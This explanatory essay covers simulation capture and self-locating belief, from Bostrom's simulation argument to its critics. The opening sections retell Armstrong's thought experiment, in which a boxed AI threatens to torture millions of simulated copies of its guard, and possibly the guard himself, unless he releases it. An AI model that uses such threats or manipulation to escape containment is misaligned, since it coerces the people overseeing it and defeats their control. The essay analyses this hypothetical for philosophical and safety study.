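# Simulation arguments, self-locating belief and the capture of people in simulations

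## What does it mean to say that an AI could capture people in simulations?

Simulation capture is a hypothetical way for a powerful AI to draw a person into a simulation by running many exact copies of the person's mind and then altering the copies. A simulation here is a computer process that reproduces a mind and enough of its surroundings that the mind notices nothing odd. Nobody can do this to a human being today. The idea interests philosophers and AI researchers because it combines questions about what people can know of their own situation, what makes someone the same person over time, and how to respond to a threat.

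### The AI in the box

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on the risks of advanced AI, published the scenario behind the idea in February 2010. It uses a familiar thought experiment in his field, in which a highly intelligent program runs on an isolated computer, the "box", and can only exchange text with its human guard, here called Dave. After failing to persuade Dave to let it out, the program tells him that unless he opens the box, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for what the copy would experience as a thousand years.

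So far the threat works only if Dave pities the copies, and he may not. The AI therefore adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and give it every experience he has had since. It will torture the copies only if they too decide to keep the box shut. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

That question implies that Dave himself may be in danger, because he could be a copy. A copy in the middle of such a replay sits at what looks like the same terminal, reads the same message and remembers Dave's whole life. Dave can't rule this out by reasoning that the AI is still waiting for his answer and so cannot have made any copies yet. Each copy would reason the same way at the same point in the replay, and would be wrong. Armstrong also proposed a variant in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, so he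 cannot dismiss the threat as a bluff.

In Armstrong's version, the AI says it will create the copies only if Dave refuses to let it out. If the original Dave opens the box, no copies ever exist, and he is the only person who hears the message. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, avoided this problem when he retold the story in April 2018. In his version, the AI made a million copies five minutes ago, whatever the listener goes on to do, and they all hear the message along with the original. If the listener believes this and nothing in his experience tells him which of the 1,000,001 he is, it seems natural to spread his confidence evenly. He then assigns a probability of about one in a million to being the original and about 99.9999 percent to being a copy.

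Alexander gave simulation capture its name and took the idea further than Armstrong had. He tentatively suggested that if consciousness is a mathematical object, two exact copies of a mind might share one stream of experience that runs in two places. If so, the listener is at first spread across one brain and a million simulations. The AI then makes the simulated copies slightly different from the brain, which splits the stream and leaves 99.9999 percent of the listener inside the computer. Alexander offered this speculation for April Fools' Day, as part of a half-serious argument for something like a God. In that argument, a benevolent superintelligence would capture people as a kindness, copying them at the moment of death so that their experience continued in a simulated world.

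### Three claims in one story

The figure of 99.9999 percent has two different meanings here. At first it measures how confident the listener should be, but by the end it measures how much of him is in a certain place. A traveller who is 90 percent sure that the airline sent her suitcase to Frankfurt does not think that 90 percent of the suitcase is there.

It helps to write out what the story asks its reader to accept:

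Belief claim: the listener should think that he is probably a copy.

Capture claim: by running copies and then altering them, the AI has moved most of the listener into its simulation.

Action claim: the listener should therefore do what the AI wants.

The belief claim can hold while the other two fail. Suppose that Ana, an engineer, falls asleep in the control room of a dam. While she sleeps, someone makes ninety-nine flesh-and-blood copies of her and puts each one in a replica of the room. In the morning, all hundred women wake and read the same message, which they know to be truthful. It explains the copying and warns that any copy who leaves the floodgates shut will get a mild headache. Only the original's controls work, and opening her floodgates would flood a town below the dam.

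Each of the hundred should think it about 99 percent likely that she is a copy. Each should also leave the gates alone, because avoiding a headache does not justify even a one percent risk of drowning a town. The risk is actually greater than that, because if all hundred reason alike and open the gates, the original is among them and the town will certainly flood. On any ordinary view, Ana has not been captured, because nothing has happened to her. She went to sleep and woke up at the dam in the same body, and ninety-nine other people now exist who are very like her. Someone who shares Alexander's supposition about consciousness could reply that Ana's experience now runs in a hundred bodies at once. That may be so, but the supposition has to come from a theory of consciousness. The odds are the same whether or not it is true, so they are not evidence for it.

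Philosophers had separated belief from action in cases of this kind well before Armstrong wrote. Elga (2002), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagined a villain in an impregnable battlestation on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never issues false or misleading messages, tells him that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same words at the same moment. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he goes through the motions of surrender within ten minutes. Elga observes that whether Dr. Evil should surrender depends on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values together ought to guide his actions, and he isolates the question of belief. Elga thinks that Dr. Evil, though he never leaves the moon, should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate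 as that he is Dr. Evil.

One claim can also hold without another in other cases. A guard who is certain that he is the original might still open the box because he cannot bear the thought of a million people in torment, and the first part of the AI's threat relies on that reaction. Another guard might fully believe the capture claim and still refuse, because he never gives in to blackmail.

### Credence and self-locating belief

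Talk of being "probably a copy" presupposes that belief comes in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and put it on a scale from 0, certainty that something is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. Elga gives the example of someone who does not know whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won baseball's World Series in 1955 but leans towards the Yankees. That person might have a credence of 0.7 in the Yankees and 0.3 in the Dodgers. (The Dodgers won. A credence can be reasonable and still favour the wrong team.)

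Dave's credence is about his own position in the world. Beliefs of this sort are called self-locating, and people form them all day long. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) give the examples of glancing at a watch to learn the time and reading a street sign to learn where one is. They add that a person can also lose confidence in such a belief, for example by finding out that the watch is broken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the subject with a story by the philosopher John Perry, which suggests that these are not simply more facts about the world. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so that he could tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and at last he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn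 sack was making a mess, but he stopped to see to the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess.

Perry's amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still cannot tell who or where he is. The philosopher David Lewis gave a more extreme example, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, yet neither god knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that someone could know all the facts about what the world contains and still have something left to learn. Not every philosopher agrees that this calls for a separate category of belief, but the examples describe Dave's problem rather well. He could have a complete inventory of the laboratory and of every process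 on the computer and still not know the answer to the AI's last question.

They also help to explain why that question has force. In another of Perry's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers agree about which of them the bear is attacking, but only one believes that it is attacking *him*, so he curls up into a ball while the other runs for help. Similarly, Dave may accept for some minutes that copies of him will suffer, and feel little more than pity, but become afraid when it occurs to him that he may be one of them.

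### Centered worlds

Philosophers use centered worlds to reason exactly about such cases. A possible world is a complete way things could be. A centered world, in the definition that Elga uses, is a possible world together with a marked individual and a marked time, written as an ordered triple (w, i, t). The world w specifies how things are, while i and t specify who one is and what time it is.

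Suppose that in Alexander's version of the story the message arrives at noon. If the listener fully trusts the AI and knows everything else about his surroundings, he has only one possible world w left to consider. That still leaves 1,000,001 centered worlds: (w, original, noon), (w, copy 1, noon), (w, copy 2, noon) and so on. In Armstrong's version the times differ too, because a copy relives the conversation after the original has refused. A copy who thinks it is noon may therefore be wrong about both the time and who he is.

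A listener who doubts the AI's honesty is uncertain both about what the world is like, since the copies may not exist, and about which person in that world he is. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, describes trying to assign credences to both kinds of hypothesis at once as the heart of what philosophers call anthropic reasoning. This becomes difficult when the possible worlds contain different numbers of people with the same evidence. Dave faces this difficulty as soon as he suspects a lie, because one possible world contains a single listener and another contains a million and one.

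### Originals, copies and simulations

The original is the person, usually a biological one, from whom someone makes copies. A copy is a second mind that has, at least at first, the same memories and experiences as the original. The two begin to diverge as soon as different things happen to them, and the capture claim depends entirely on the effects of that divergence.

A copy's memories can be accurate about everything except whose life they record. Dr. Evil's duplicate remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but that childhood was Dr. Evil's. Elga compares the duplicate to a person who has just received transplanted memories, including one of holding a beloved one-eyed teddy bear. That person should be confident that somebody once held such a bear, and equally confident that it was somebody else. Dave can therefore trust his memories as a history of Dave and still wonder whether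 he is the man who lived through it.

A copy need not be a computer simulation. Dr. Evil's duplicate lives in a physical replica of the battlestation, and Ana's copies are flesh and blood. Armstrong's copies are simulations, so his scenario also assumes substrate independence, the thesis that a mind can run on materials other than brain tissue if the right processes take place. Chess has this kind of independence. Two players can start a game on a wooden board, continue it by post and finish it on a screen, and it remains one game because only the positions and moves matter. Whether minds are like chess in this respect is disputed. If they are not, and no computer process feels anything, then Dave could rule out being a simulation by noticing that he is experiencing something, and the belief claim would fail along with the rest of Armstrong's scenario.

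### How the idea developed

Most of the ideas were available before anyone combined them. Perry and Lewis published their examples of self-locating belief in the late 1970s. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, which includes a duplicate and a threat of torture, appeared as a preprint in August 2002 and in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2004.

Between those two dates, in 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his simulation argument, which concerns all of humankind and involves no threat. It starts from the number of simulated people that advanced civilisations might one day create. Carlsmith formulates this type of argument as the claim that we should be highly confident that simulated beings of certain types do not greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or that we are simulated ourselves, or both. The simulated people in Bostrom's argument need not be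 copies of particular people.

Armstrong's 2010 scenario combines the threat and duplicates of Elga's story with the computer simulation and large numbers of Bostrom's argument. In it, the agent that benefits from the threat can also make the copies. Elga's defenders of the Earth needed a laboratory and a replica battlestation to produce a single duplicate, which left Dr. Evil with even odds of being that duplicate. An AI that can simulate a mind once can presumably do it again with more computing time, so within the limits of its hardware it can choose the odds that its listener is a simulation. Alexander made the capture claim in 2018, after the other three.

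## How does Bostrom's simulation argument work?

In Armstrong's story, the AI gives Dave, the guard, a number to reason with, but nobody has told us how many simulated people exist. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) therefore derives a formula for the fraction of people who live in simulations, based on what advanced civilisations might be able and willing to do. He then argues that each person's confidence that they are simulated should equal that fraction.

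### The formula

Bostrom's argument concerns ancestor-simulations, each of which reproduces the entire mental history of a civilisation like ours. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that known physical laws and limits on materials and energy allow. The formula needs four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
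- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain at least some interested individuals with the means to run a significant number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

The derivation is a matter of counting. Suppose that there are C civilisations at our level. Between them they contain C × H unsimulated people. Of these civilisations, C × f_P become posthuman, and C × f_P × f_I are also interested in ancestor-simulations. Together they run C × f_P × f_I × N_I of them. Each one replays a history with H people in it, so there are C × f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated people. The fraction of all people who are simulated, f_sim, is this number divided by the number of simulated and unsimulated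 people together:

f_sim = (C × f_P × f_I × N_I × H) / (C × f_P × f_I × N_I × H + C × H)

Every term contains C × H, which cancels:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The product f_P × f_I × N_I is simply the number of simulated people for each unsimulated one.

If 1 percent of 10,000 civilisations become posthuman, and 1 percent of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, one civilisation runs them. If it runs a million, there are a million simulated histories and 10,000 unsimulated ones, a ratio of 100 to 1. The fraction of all people who are simulated, f_sim, is then 100/101, or about 0.99.

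Other values give very different results:

| f_P | f_I | N_I | Simulated people per unsimulated person | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 million | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 trillion | 100 million | 0.99999999 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

### Why one of three propositions must hold

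Bostrom thinks that N_I is extremely large. If so, f_sim can stay well below 1 only if f_P or f_I is tiny. Suppose that N_I is a trillion and f_sim is less than 0.99. There are then fewer than 99 simulated people for each unsimulated one, so f_P × f_I is less than 99 in a trillion, or roughly one in ten billion. Two fractions with so small a product cannot both be moderate, and at least one of them must be below one in a hundred thousand. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

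1. Almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

If proposition 1 is true, humankind will very likely never become posthuman, but we will not necessarily die out soon. We could stay near our present level of technology for a long time, or civilisation could collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely.

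Proposition 2 is more demanding than it looks, because one rich enthusiast can be enough to make a civilisation count as interested. A shared belief that ancestor-simulations are wrong would make it true only if almost every civilisation could also enforce a ban. It would also be true if almost all posthumans lost the desire to run them. In *The Simulation Argument*, an annotated list of the literature, Bostrom considers whether civilisations will abstain for fear that their own simulators would shut them down. He replies that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of civilisations cared more about running simulations than about that risk. In the fourth row of the table, one interested civilisation in ten billion posthuman ones is enough to put half of all people in simulations.

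The formula does not establish which of the propositions is true, though people often report the argument as if it did. Bostrom presents the claim that simulated beings would vastly outnumber the original population as one of three possibilities, but *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for signs of alien technology, reports it as his conclusion. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly between the three. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 piece by Bostrom for a probability of about 20 percent that we are simulated, and Bostrom (2008), in *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations*, said he believed we probably are not. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gave the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declined to name a number. He also remarks that people who accept the argument often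 find it obvious which proposition is true, but they do not all pick the same one.

Bostrom's list of alternatives may also be too short. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that Bostrom's paper makes background assumptions whose failure would offer other ways to escape proposition 3. One is that conscious simulations are possible. Another is that posthumans will not produce great numbers of *unsimulated* people with experiences like ours, for instance by restaging human history with biological bodies on other planets. The formula leaves such people out. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to expect simulated people to outnumber them, because each simulated person would take fewer physical resources, but he regards this as a substantive assumption and would rather list its failure among the alternatives.

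### How many simulations could there be?

To show that N_I could be enormous, Bostrom estimates what an ancestor-simulation would cost. One estimate of the computing power of a human brain scales up from a well-understood piece of tissue in the retina and gives 10^14 operations per second, a 1 followed by fourteen zeros. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10^16 to 10^17. Bostrom then supposes that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, with about 30 million seconds in a year. He puts the total for the mental history of humankind at 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His own inputs actually give 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, so he is out by a factor of about fifteen.)

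He compares this with an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles engineers already understand. On his figures, such a machine could simulate all of human history in a millionth of a second or less, though on the corrected figures it might need fifteen millionths of a second.

Bostrom says that errors of several orders of magnitude hardly matter, and a rough calculation shows why. Using the higher corrected estimate of the computation required, one planetary computer could run about two trillion ancestor-simulations in a year, or in a thousand years using a thousandth of its capacity. If each simulation required a million times more computation, the computer could still run two million in a year. If 1 percent of civilisations become posthuman and 1 percent of those are interested in running simulations, that still makes 200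 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and f_sim is about 0.995. But if each simulation required a trillion times more computation than estimated, the same computer could run only two in a year, and the argument would work only if a civilisation had many such machines or ran them for much longer.

These estimates cover only brains, not the world around them. Bostrom thinks that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without new physics, but that a convincing simulation needs much less. The simulators could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress the distant stars, and fill in what lies under a microscope only when somebody looks. If a person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again. Chalmers is more cautious about such shortcuts. A hurricane, for example,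 leaves countless traces that people may later analyse, and these could reveal that the simulators used a simplified model. Simulators could simplify more if they controlled what people observe and when.

### From the fraction to one's own credence

Suppose that proposition 3 is true and we know it. It may seem obvious that we are then probably simulated ourselves, but the formula only counts people and does not tell any of them what to believe. Bostrom connects the two with what he calls a bland indifference principle. If someone knows that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and has no information that makes their own experiences any more or less likely than others to be simulated, then their credence that they are simulated should be x. In symbols, where Cr stands for credence and SIM for the hypothesis that one is in a simulation:

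Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

The vertical bar means "given that". If 99 percent of people are simulated, one's credence should be 0.99.

Bostrom treats his indifference principle as easiest to defend when all the minds in question have exactly the same experiences and information. But he needs it to hold more widely, because the people in ancestor-simulations have different experiences from one another and from us. To defend the broader principle, he imagines that 30 percent of people (he writes x percent) carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA. The sequence has no noticeable effects and no known connection with any observable trait. Someone who has never had a DNA test should think it 30 percent likely that they carry it, even though no two carriers have the same experiences. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to being in a simulation, as long as we cannot predict any difference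 between simulated and unsimulated experience.

Bostrom also appeals to betting. If 99 percent of people are simulated, then 99 percent win if everyone bets that they are simulated, and only 1 percent win if everyone bets that they are not. This shows which bet does better when everyone makes the same one. It is less persuasive to a philosopher who thinks that unsimulated people have evidence that simulated people lack, since that philosopher would recommend different bets to the two groups.

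In his remaining defence, Bostrom supposes that the fraction rises from 98 percent to 99.9999 percent and then to 100. At 100 percent we could deduce that we are simulated, so it seems reasonable for our credence to approach certainty as the fraction approaches 100 percent. He returned to this in an exchange of letters that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) published in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*. Bostrom asked whether the alternative was to be certain that we are simulated if everybody is, but certain that we are not if even one person like us is outside. He also imagined someone who goes in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. It would be odd for that person to insist every morning that today is a day outside.

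*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) considers Bostrom's argument similar in some respects to the Doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to predict how long humanity will last. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If each of us reasons as if we were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, we should expect to be somewhere near the middle of the sequence, so the total is unlikely to be vastly greater than 100 billion. The paper notes that at present population levels this could leave humanity only a few centuries.

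Bostrom thinks that the Doomsday argument needs a much stronger premise than his own. For it to work, we must treat ourselves as a random sample from all of history even though we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. His principle applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to. It is rather like the reasoning of someone at a raffle who knows that 99 out of 100 tickets are blue and, without having looked at his own, thinks that it is probably blue. One can accept that inference and still doubt the Doomsday argument, which is more like reading the number 60 on a ticket and concluding that the organisers probably printed few tickets.

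For someone who does not know what fraction of people are simulated, Chalmers derives a rule from a similar principle: their credence in being simulated should equal the fraction they expect on average. If they give each of Bostrom's three propositions a credence of one third, and think that hardly anyone is simulated if proposition 1 or 2 is true, the result is about one third. Chalmers also notices a slip in the wording of Bostrom's conclusion. The abstract of the 2003 paper gives the third possibility as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". But almost everyone could be simulated without our having any idea of it, and then we would not be entitled to near certainty. Chalmers concludes that we should be highly confident that *either* we are simulated *or* something prevents simulated people from becoming the majority.

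Bostrom says that if we run ancestor-simulations ourselves, this will be strong evidence against propositions 1 and 2, and we will have to conclude that we are simulated. But Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, warns against too readily assuming that finding many simulations would raise one's odds of being in one.

### The flaw in the averages

The derivation above, like Bostrom's paper, mistakenly uses the same average population, H, for civilisations that run simulations and for those that do not. Bostrom and Kulczycki showed in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011) that the formula can fail badly if the two averages differ.

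A hypothetical universe has only two civilisations. Ten trillion people live in the first before it dies out without becoming posthuman. The second becomes posthuman after only ten billion people have lived in it, and it runs 100 ancestor-simulations. Half of the civilisations become posthuman, and all of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, so f_P is 0.5, f_I is 1 and N_I is 100. The formula gives 50/51, or about 98 percent.

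Counting the people shows that the true fraction is very different, about 9 percent. Each simulation contains ten billion people, so one trillion people are simulated and 10.01 trillion are not. None of the three propositions holds in this universe, although Bostrom argued that at least one of them must always hold.

The correct calculation multiplies each civilisation's population by the number of simulations it runs, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of people. Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two separate ways to recover the original conclusion from this calculation.

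Bostrom and Kulczycki first suggest assuming that the two kinds of civilisation do not differ in population by an astronomically large factor. In the example, the first civilisation has a thousand times as many people as the second, enough to outnumber the people in 100 simulations. A million simulations, however, would contain 10,000 trillion people and bring the true fraction of people who are simulated to 99.9 percent. As an illustration, they allow the populations to differ by up to a factor of a million. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they do so, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to exceed this limit. With 20 billion people alive at a time, that would take about 100 million years, and they think a species like ours would by then have either died out or become posthuman.

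This repair weakens the argument more than Bostrom and Kulczycki realised. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found that their proof relies on a different inequality from the one they describe. With a gap of up to a million, and with "close to zero" meaning below 1 percent and "close to one" meaning above 99 percent, a civilisation has to run about a trillion ancestor-simulations before it counts as having run a significant number. That may be achievable, since on Bostrom's estimates a planetary computer could run that many in about half a year. But such a high threshold makes proposition 2 much easier to satisfy, because a civilisation that ran a billion simulations of its entire past would now count as not interested enough in running them.

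The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor with a clock speed of one megahertz, and suppose that the reader's rank is one billion. No history can contain more than one person with that rank, however large its population. If both civilisations in the example invent such a processor, there are 102 people of rank one billion, one in each of the two unsimulated histories and one in each of the 100 simulations. A reader who knows only this rank should be about 98 percent confident of being simulated, the figure the faulty formula gave. The huge population of the first civilisation no longer matters, because almost all of its members know they have a different rank.

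### Simulations of a single person

Bostrom also considers "me-simulations", in which only one mind is conscious and everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough to avoid suspicion. An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people, so there would have to be about 100 billion times as many me-simulations as ancestor-simulations for most simulated people to live in them. Bostrom says we should not think we are in a me-simulation unless we think they are that common.

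A me-simulation could need far less computing power than an ancestor-simulation, which would make that ratio less prohibitive than it sounds. If shadow-people took no computing power, the amount needed for one ancestor-simulation could run 100 billion me-simulations. Bostrom doubts that shadow-people would take so little, and he suspects that it may be impossible to imitate a human being perfectly without producing a conscious one. Schwitzgebel replied that it depends on how long the simulation lasts. He had been alone in his office for half an hour, in contact with others only over the internet, and imitations without consciousness would probably have been enough to deceive him for that long. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* goes further and predicts that simulations centred on one person, which need little computing power, will be among the most common kinds.

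When an AI announces such simulations, Dave needs to know how many of the people reading the message with his memories are simulated. He no longer needs to know whether most simulated people live alone. If a million copies of him are running, nearly all of these readers are simulated, however many ancestor-simulations exist elsewhere. The copies have exactly his experiences, which is the case that Bostrom finds easiest, so Dave does not have to compare himself with people whose experiences differ from his. If he believes the AI, he also does not have to wonder whether anyone will ever be able or willing to run simulations.

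The simulations also take little computation. To give a million copies five minutes each, the AI has to simulate 300 million seconds of experience, or about as much as one person has in ten years. By Bostrom's estimate of what a brain requires, that is at most about 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a billionth of what he allows for human history. The weak point in Dave's reasoning is that he got the number of copies from the AI, which wants him to open the box. Bostrom had to guess how civilisations that nobody has ever seen would behave, but none of them stood to gain from his answer.

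## Does what we know about the world undercut the simulation argument?

Bostrom's indifference principle applies only to people who have no information about whether they are simulated. Most people would say they have plenty, since they have hands, remember last night, and know that nobody on Earth can yet simulate a human mind. Several philosophers have argued that such ordinary knowledge blocks the inference from "most people are simulated" to "I am probably simulated".

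### Four readings of the indifference principle

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson expects simulated people to far outnumber human beings one day, and disputes only what Bostrom concludes from that. He argues that Bostrom's principle about simulations is plausible only as an instance of a general rule: if one's only evidence about whether one has some property is that a fraction x of all people have it, one's credence in having it should be x. Weatherson tests four readings of this rule on an imaginary, perfectly rational person called Rat.

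On the simplest reading, the rule applies to every property and to what Rat believes now. Read this way, the rule is false, as Bostrom himself notes. Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be quite sure that she likes them.

Weatherson gives a counterexample to the obvious repair, which is to limit the rule to properties that Rat does not know whether she has. In it, Rat spends an evening thinking about Bostrom's argument while she listens to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens, watches baseball, drinks beer in her rocking chair and stubs her toe. She is confident that nobody else has ever had an evening quite like it. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are *either* a human being who had such an evening *or* a simulated person who did not. If 90 percent of people are simulated, then about 90 percent are also sumans, because hardly anyone had such an evening.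 Rat does not know whether she is simulated or whether she is a suman, so the rule requires a credence of about 0.9 in each. But she did have the evening, so she is a suman only if she is human. The rule therefore requires her to be about 90 percent confident that she is simulated and about 90 percent confident that she is not.

The third reading bans trick properties like this one, but it also bans the property of being simulated, so the rule no longer supports Bostrom's conclusion. It bars the rule whenever a person has more specific knowledge of the kind Rat has about sumans, namely that if she is a suman, she is one of the rare sumans who had the evening. Rat also knows that if she is simulated, she is one of the rare simulated people who had the evening.

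The last reading makes the rule govern Rat's prior credences, the ones she should have before she gets any evidence about herself. Weatherson finds this fairly reasonable. But it supports Bostrom only if everything that Rat learns afterwards is neutral, making it neither more nor less likely that she is simulated, and he gives three reasons to doubt that:

- Her evidence may include more than her experiences.
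- Facts can be neutral one at a time and informative together. If someone tosses two coins, learning that the first landed heads does not affect the odds that they match, and neither does learning only that the second did, but the two facts together settle the matter.
- Having no reason to think that the evidence favours one side is different from having a reason to think that it is neutral. If we confuse the two, we can also "show" that Rat's evening is neutral about whether she is a suman, which it plainly is not.

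Weatherson concludes that Rat breaks no rule of reasoning if she is confident that she is human, but he does not claim that she ought to be confident of this.

Bostrom replied in 2005. According to his summary in *The Simulation Argument*, Weatherson misinterprets the principle, offers no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and does not address the original arguments for it. This reply has some merit. The untested person in Bostrom's DNA example has also had evenings unlike anyone else's, and could invent a word like "suman" to discredit the 30 percent figure, but ignoring the figure for that reason would be foolish. Weatherson's example does show that using such figures requires judgement about which facts are relevant. That judgement is easy in the DNA case, because Bostrom stipulates that the sequence has no noticeable effects. It is harder for simulations, because nobody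 has studied how the experiences of simulated people differ from ours.

### Evidence that a simulated twin would lack

Suppose that Rat, who is human, is looking at her hands while a simulated person has the same experience. Internalists about evidence think that a person's evidence consists of how things seem to them, so on their view the two have the same evidence. Externalists think that evidence can also include facts about the outside world. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. If Rat knows that she has hands, that fact is part of her evidence, and her simulated twin, who has no hands, cannot share it. The twin will not notice that she lacks this evidence, because on Williamson's view people do not always know what their evidence is.

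If externalists are right, most people with Rat's experiences could be simulated even though nobody with her *evidence* is, so her evidence would not be neutral about whether she is simulated. Weatherson adds that some internalists could say much the same. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine identified evidence with the stimulation of the sense organs, and a simulated person has no eyes for light to stimulate.

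A typical internalist can deny that Rat and her twin differ in their evidence. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers offers a reply that is meant to work even if externalism is true. Suppose a reliable authority tells him that half of the world's people, chosen at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal-looking scene. He then seems to see a cat. Even if he didn't receive the drug and the cat is real, he should be only 50 percent confident that he is seeing a cat. Similarly, a visitor who knows that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms should be 90 percent confident that she is looking at a hologram, even if the zebra in front of her is real. Chalmers thinks the same goes for someone who knows that in nine out of ten worlds all the tables are simulated.

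Most externalists can accept this, because they allow that other information can defeat the evidence of one's eyes. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds, more radically, that the visitor may still *know* that the zebra is real after hearing about the holograms. But even she considers it unreasonable for the visitor to go on believing it. So externalism does little to help Rat once she knows that most people with her experiences are simulated.

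It is less clear that she could ever know this. In Chalmers's example, the news about the drug comes from an authority who is not under suspicion, but our reasons to expect simulations come from our own observations of the world, which the argument calls into question.

### Bookshelves and squid people

Carlsmith distinguishes two types of simulation argument and thinks the more familiar one fails. The familiar argument starts from our ordinary picture of the world, in which humans live on Earth now and their descendants may run simulations later. We draw a map of everyone in this picture with experiences roughly like ours, see that most of them are simulated, and realise that we don't know where on the map we are.

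Some people really can't tell from their evidence whether they are simulated. Suppose that nine simulated people and one unsimulated person wake up in identical white rooms, each with a different random number written on one hand and a truthful sign explaining the set-up. Someone who finds the number 3 on her hand should be about 90 percent confident that she is simulated. But if she also reads on the sign that all the simulated people are squid-people with tentacles, and she has human arms, she can tell at once that she is the unsimulated person.

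Carlsmith argues that our position is more like hers. He imagines a world government that will allow vast numbers of simulations, but only of squid-people. We could tell that we were not in one by looking at our arms. In a more realistic version, the government runs detailed simulations of the twenty-first century, but many particulars have been lost to history, including exactly which books were on Carlsmith's shelves. He can see those books, and nobody in the simulations can. If seeing our arms is enough to show that we are not in the squid-people simulations, then seeing his books is enough to show that he is not in these.

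Carlsmith agrees that this feels like cheating, and he illustrates why with another case. A scientist is about to press a button that will create nine simulated copies of herself, with exactly the experiences she is having now. Each copy will also seem to be about to press the button, so she should worry that she is one of them. If the scanner cannot reproduce the random speckles of light in her visual field, the copies will see different speckles, but it would be silly for her to pick one out and conclude that she is not a copy. Carlsmith concludes that the argument from our ordinary picture fails, but that we may have other grounds for its conclusion.

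Looking at the bookshelf doesn't help Dave work out whether he is in a simulation, because his copies see the same books and even the same speckles. If he believes the AI, he really doesn't know whether he is the original or one of the copies.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch accuses the simulation argument of selective scepticism, because it relies on what we have learned about computers while doubting what we have learned about where we live. If we are simulated, our computers may be a poor guide to the ones outside the simulation. Bostrom answers that if we are simulated, simulations exist, and if we are not, our evidence is sound and the argument works. Carlsmith thinks the second half of this answer is confused. In a world where we are not simulated, no argument can make it true that we are, so the argument can't shift any of the credence we give to such worlds to the simulation hypothesis.

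### Starting before the evidence

Carlsmith's other type of argument begins with what it would be reasonable to believe before observing anything. He imagines an angel called Bertha questioning a soul that is waiting to be born. She tells the soul that the world will contain one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and that somewhere in it a man called Joe will own a particular set of books. The soul sees no reason to think Joe is more likely to be in any one of these centuries than in another, so it gives equal credence to ten possible worlds, each with Joe in a different century.

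The soul is then born as Joe and sees the books. This does not help him choose between the ten worlds, because all of them contain someone who sees those books. If he is 5 percent confident that he is the unsimulated Joe, he must also give 5 percent to each of the nine alternatives, or 45 percent in all. So he can never be more than 10 percent confident that he is unsimulated.

On this account, Joe's mistake was to draw only one map. In the squid-people case too, he should compare a world in which humans simulate squid-people with one in which some other animal simulates humans, who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people themselves. He can't tell from his arms which of these worlds he is in. He may think humans are much more likely to do the simulating, but a large enough number of simulated planets can outweigh this. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated planets, and he gives ten units of credence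 to being on the unsimulated one and one unit to being on each of the others. He is still a hundred times more confident that he is simulated than that he is not.

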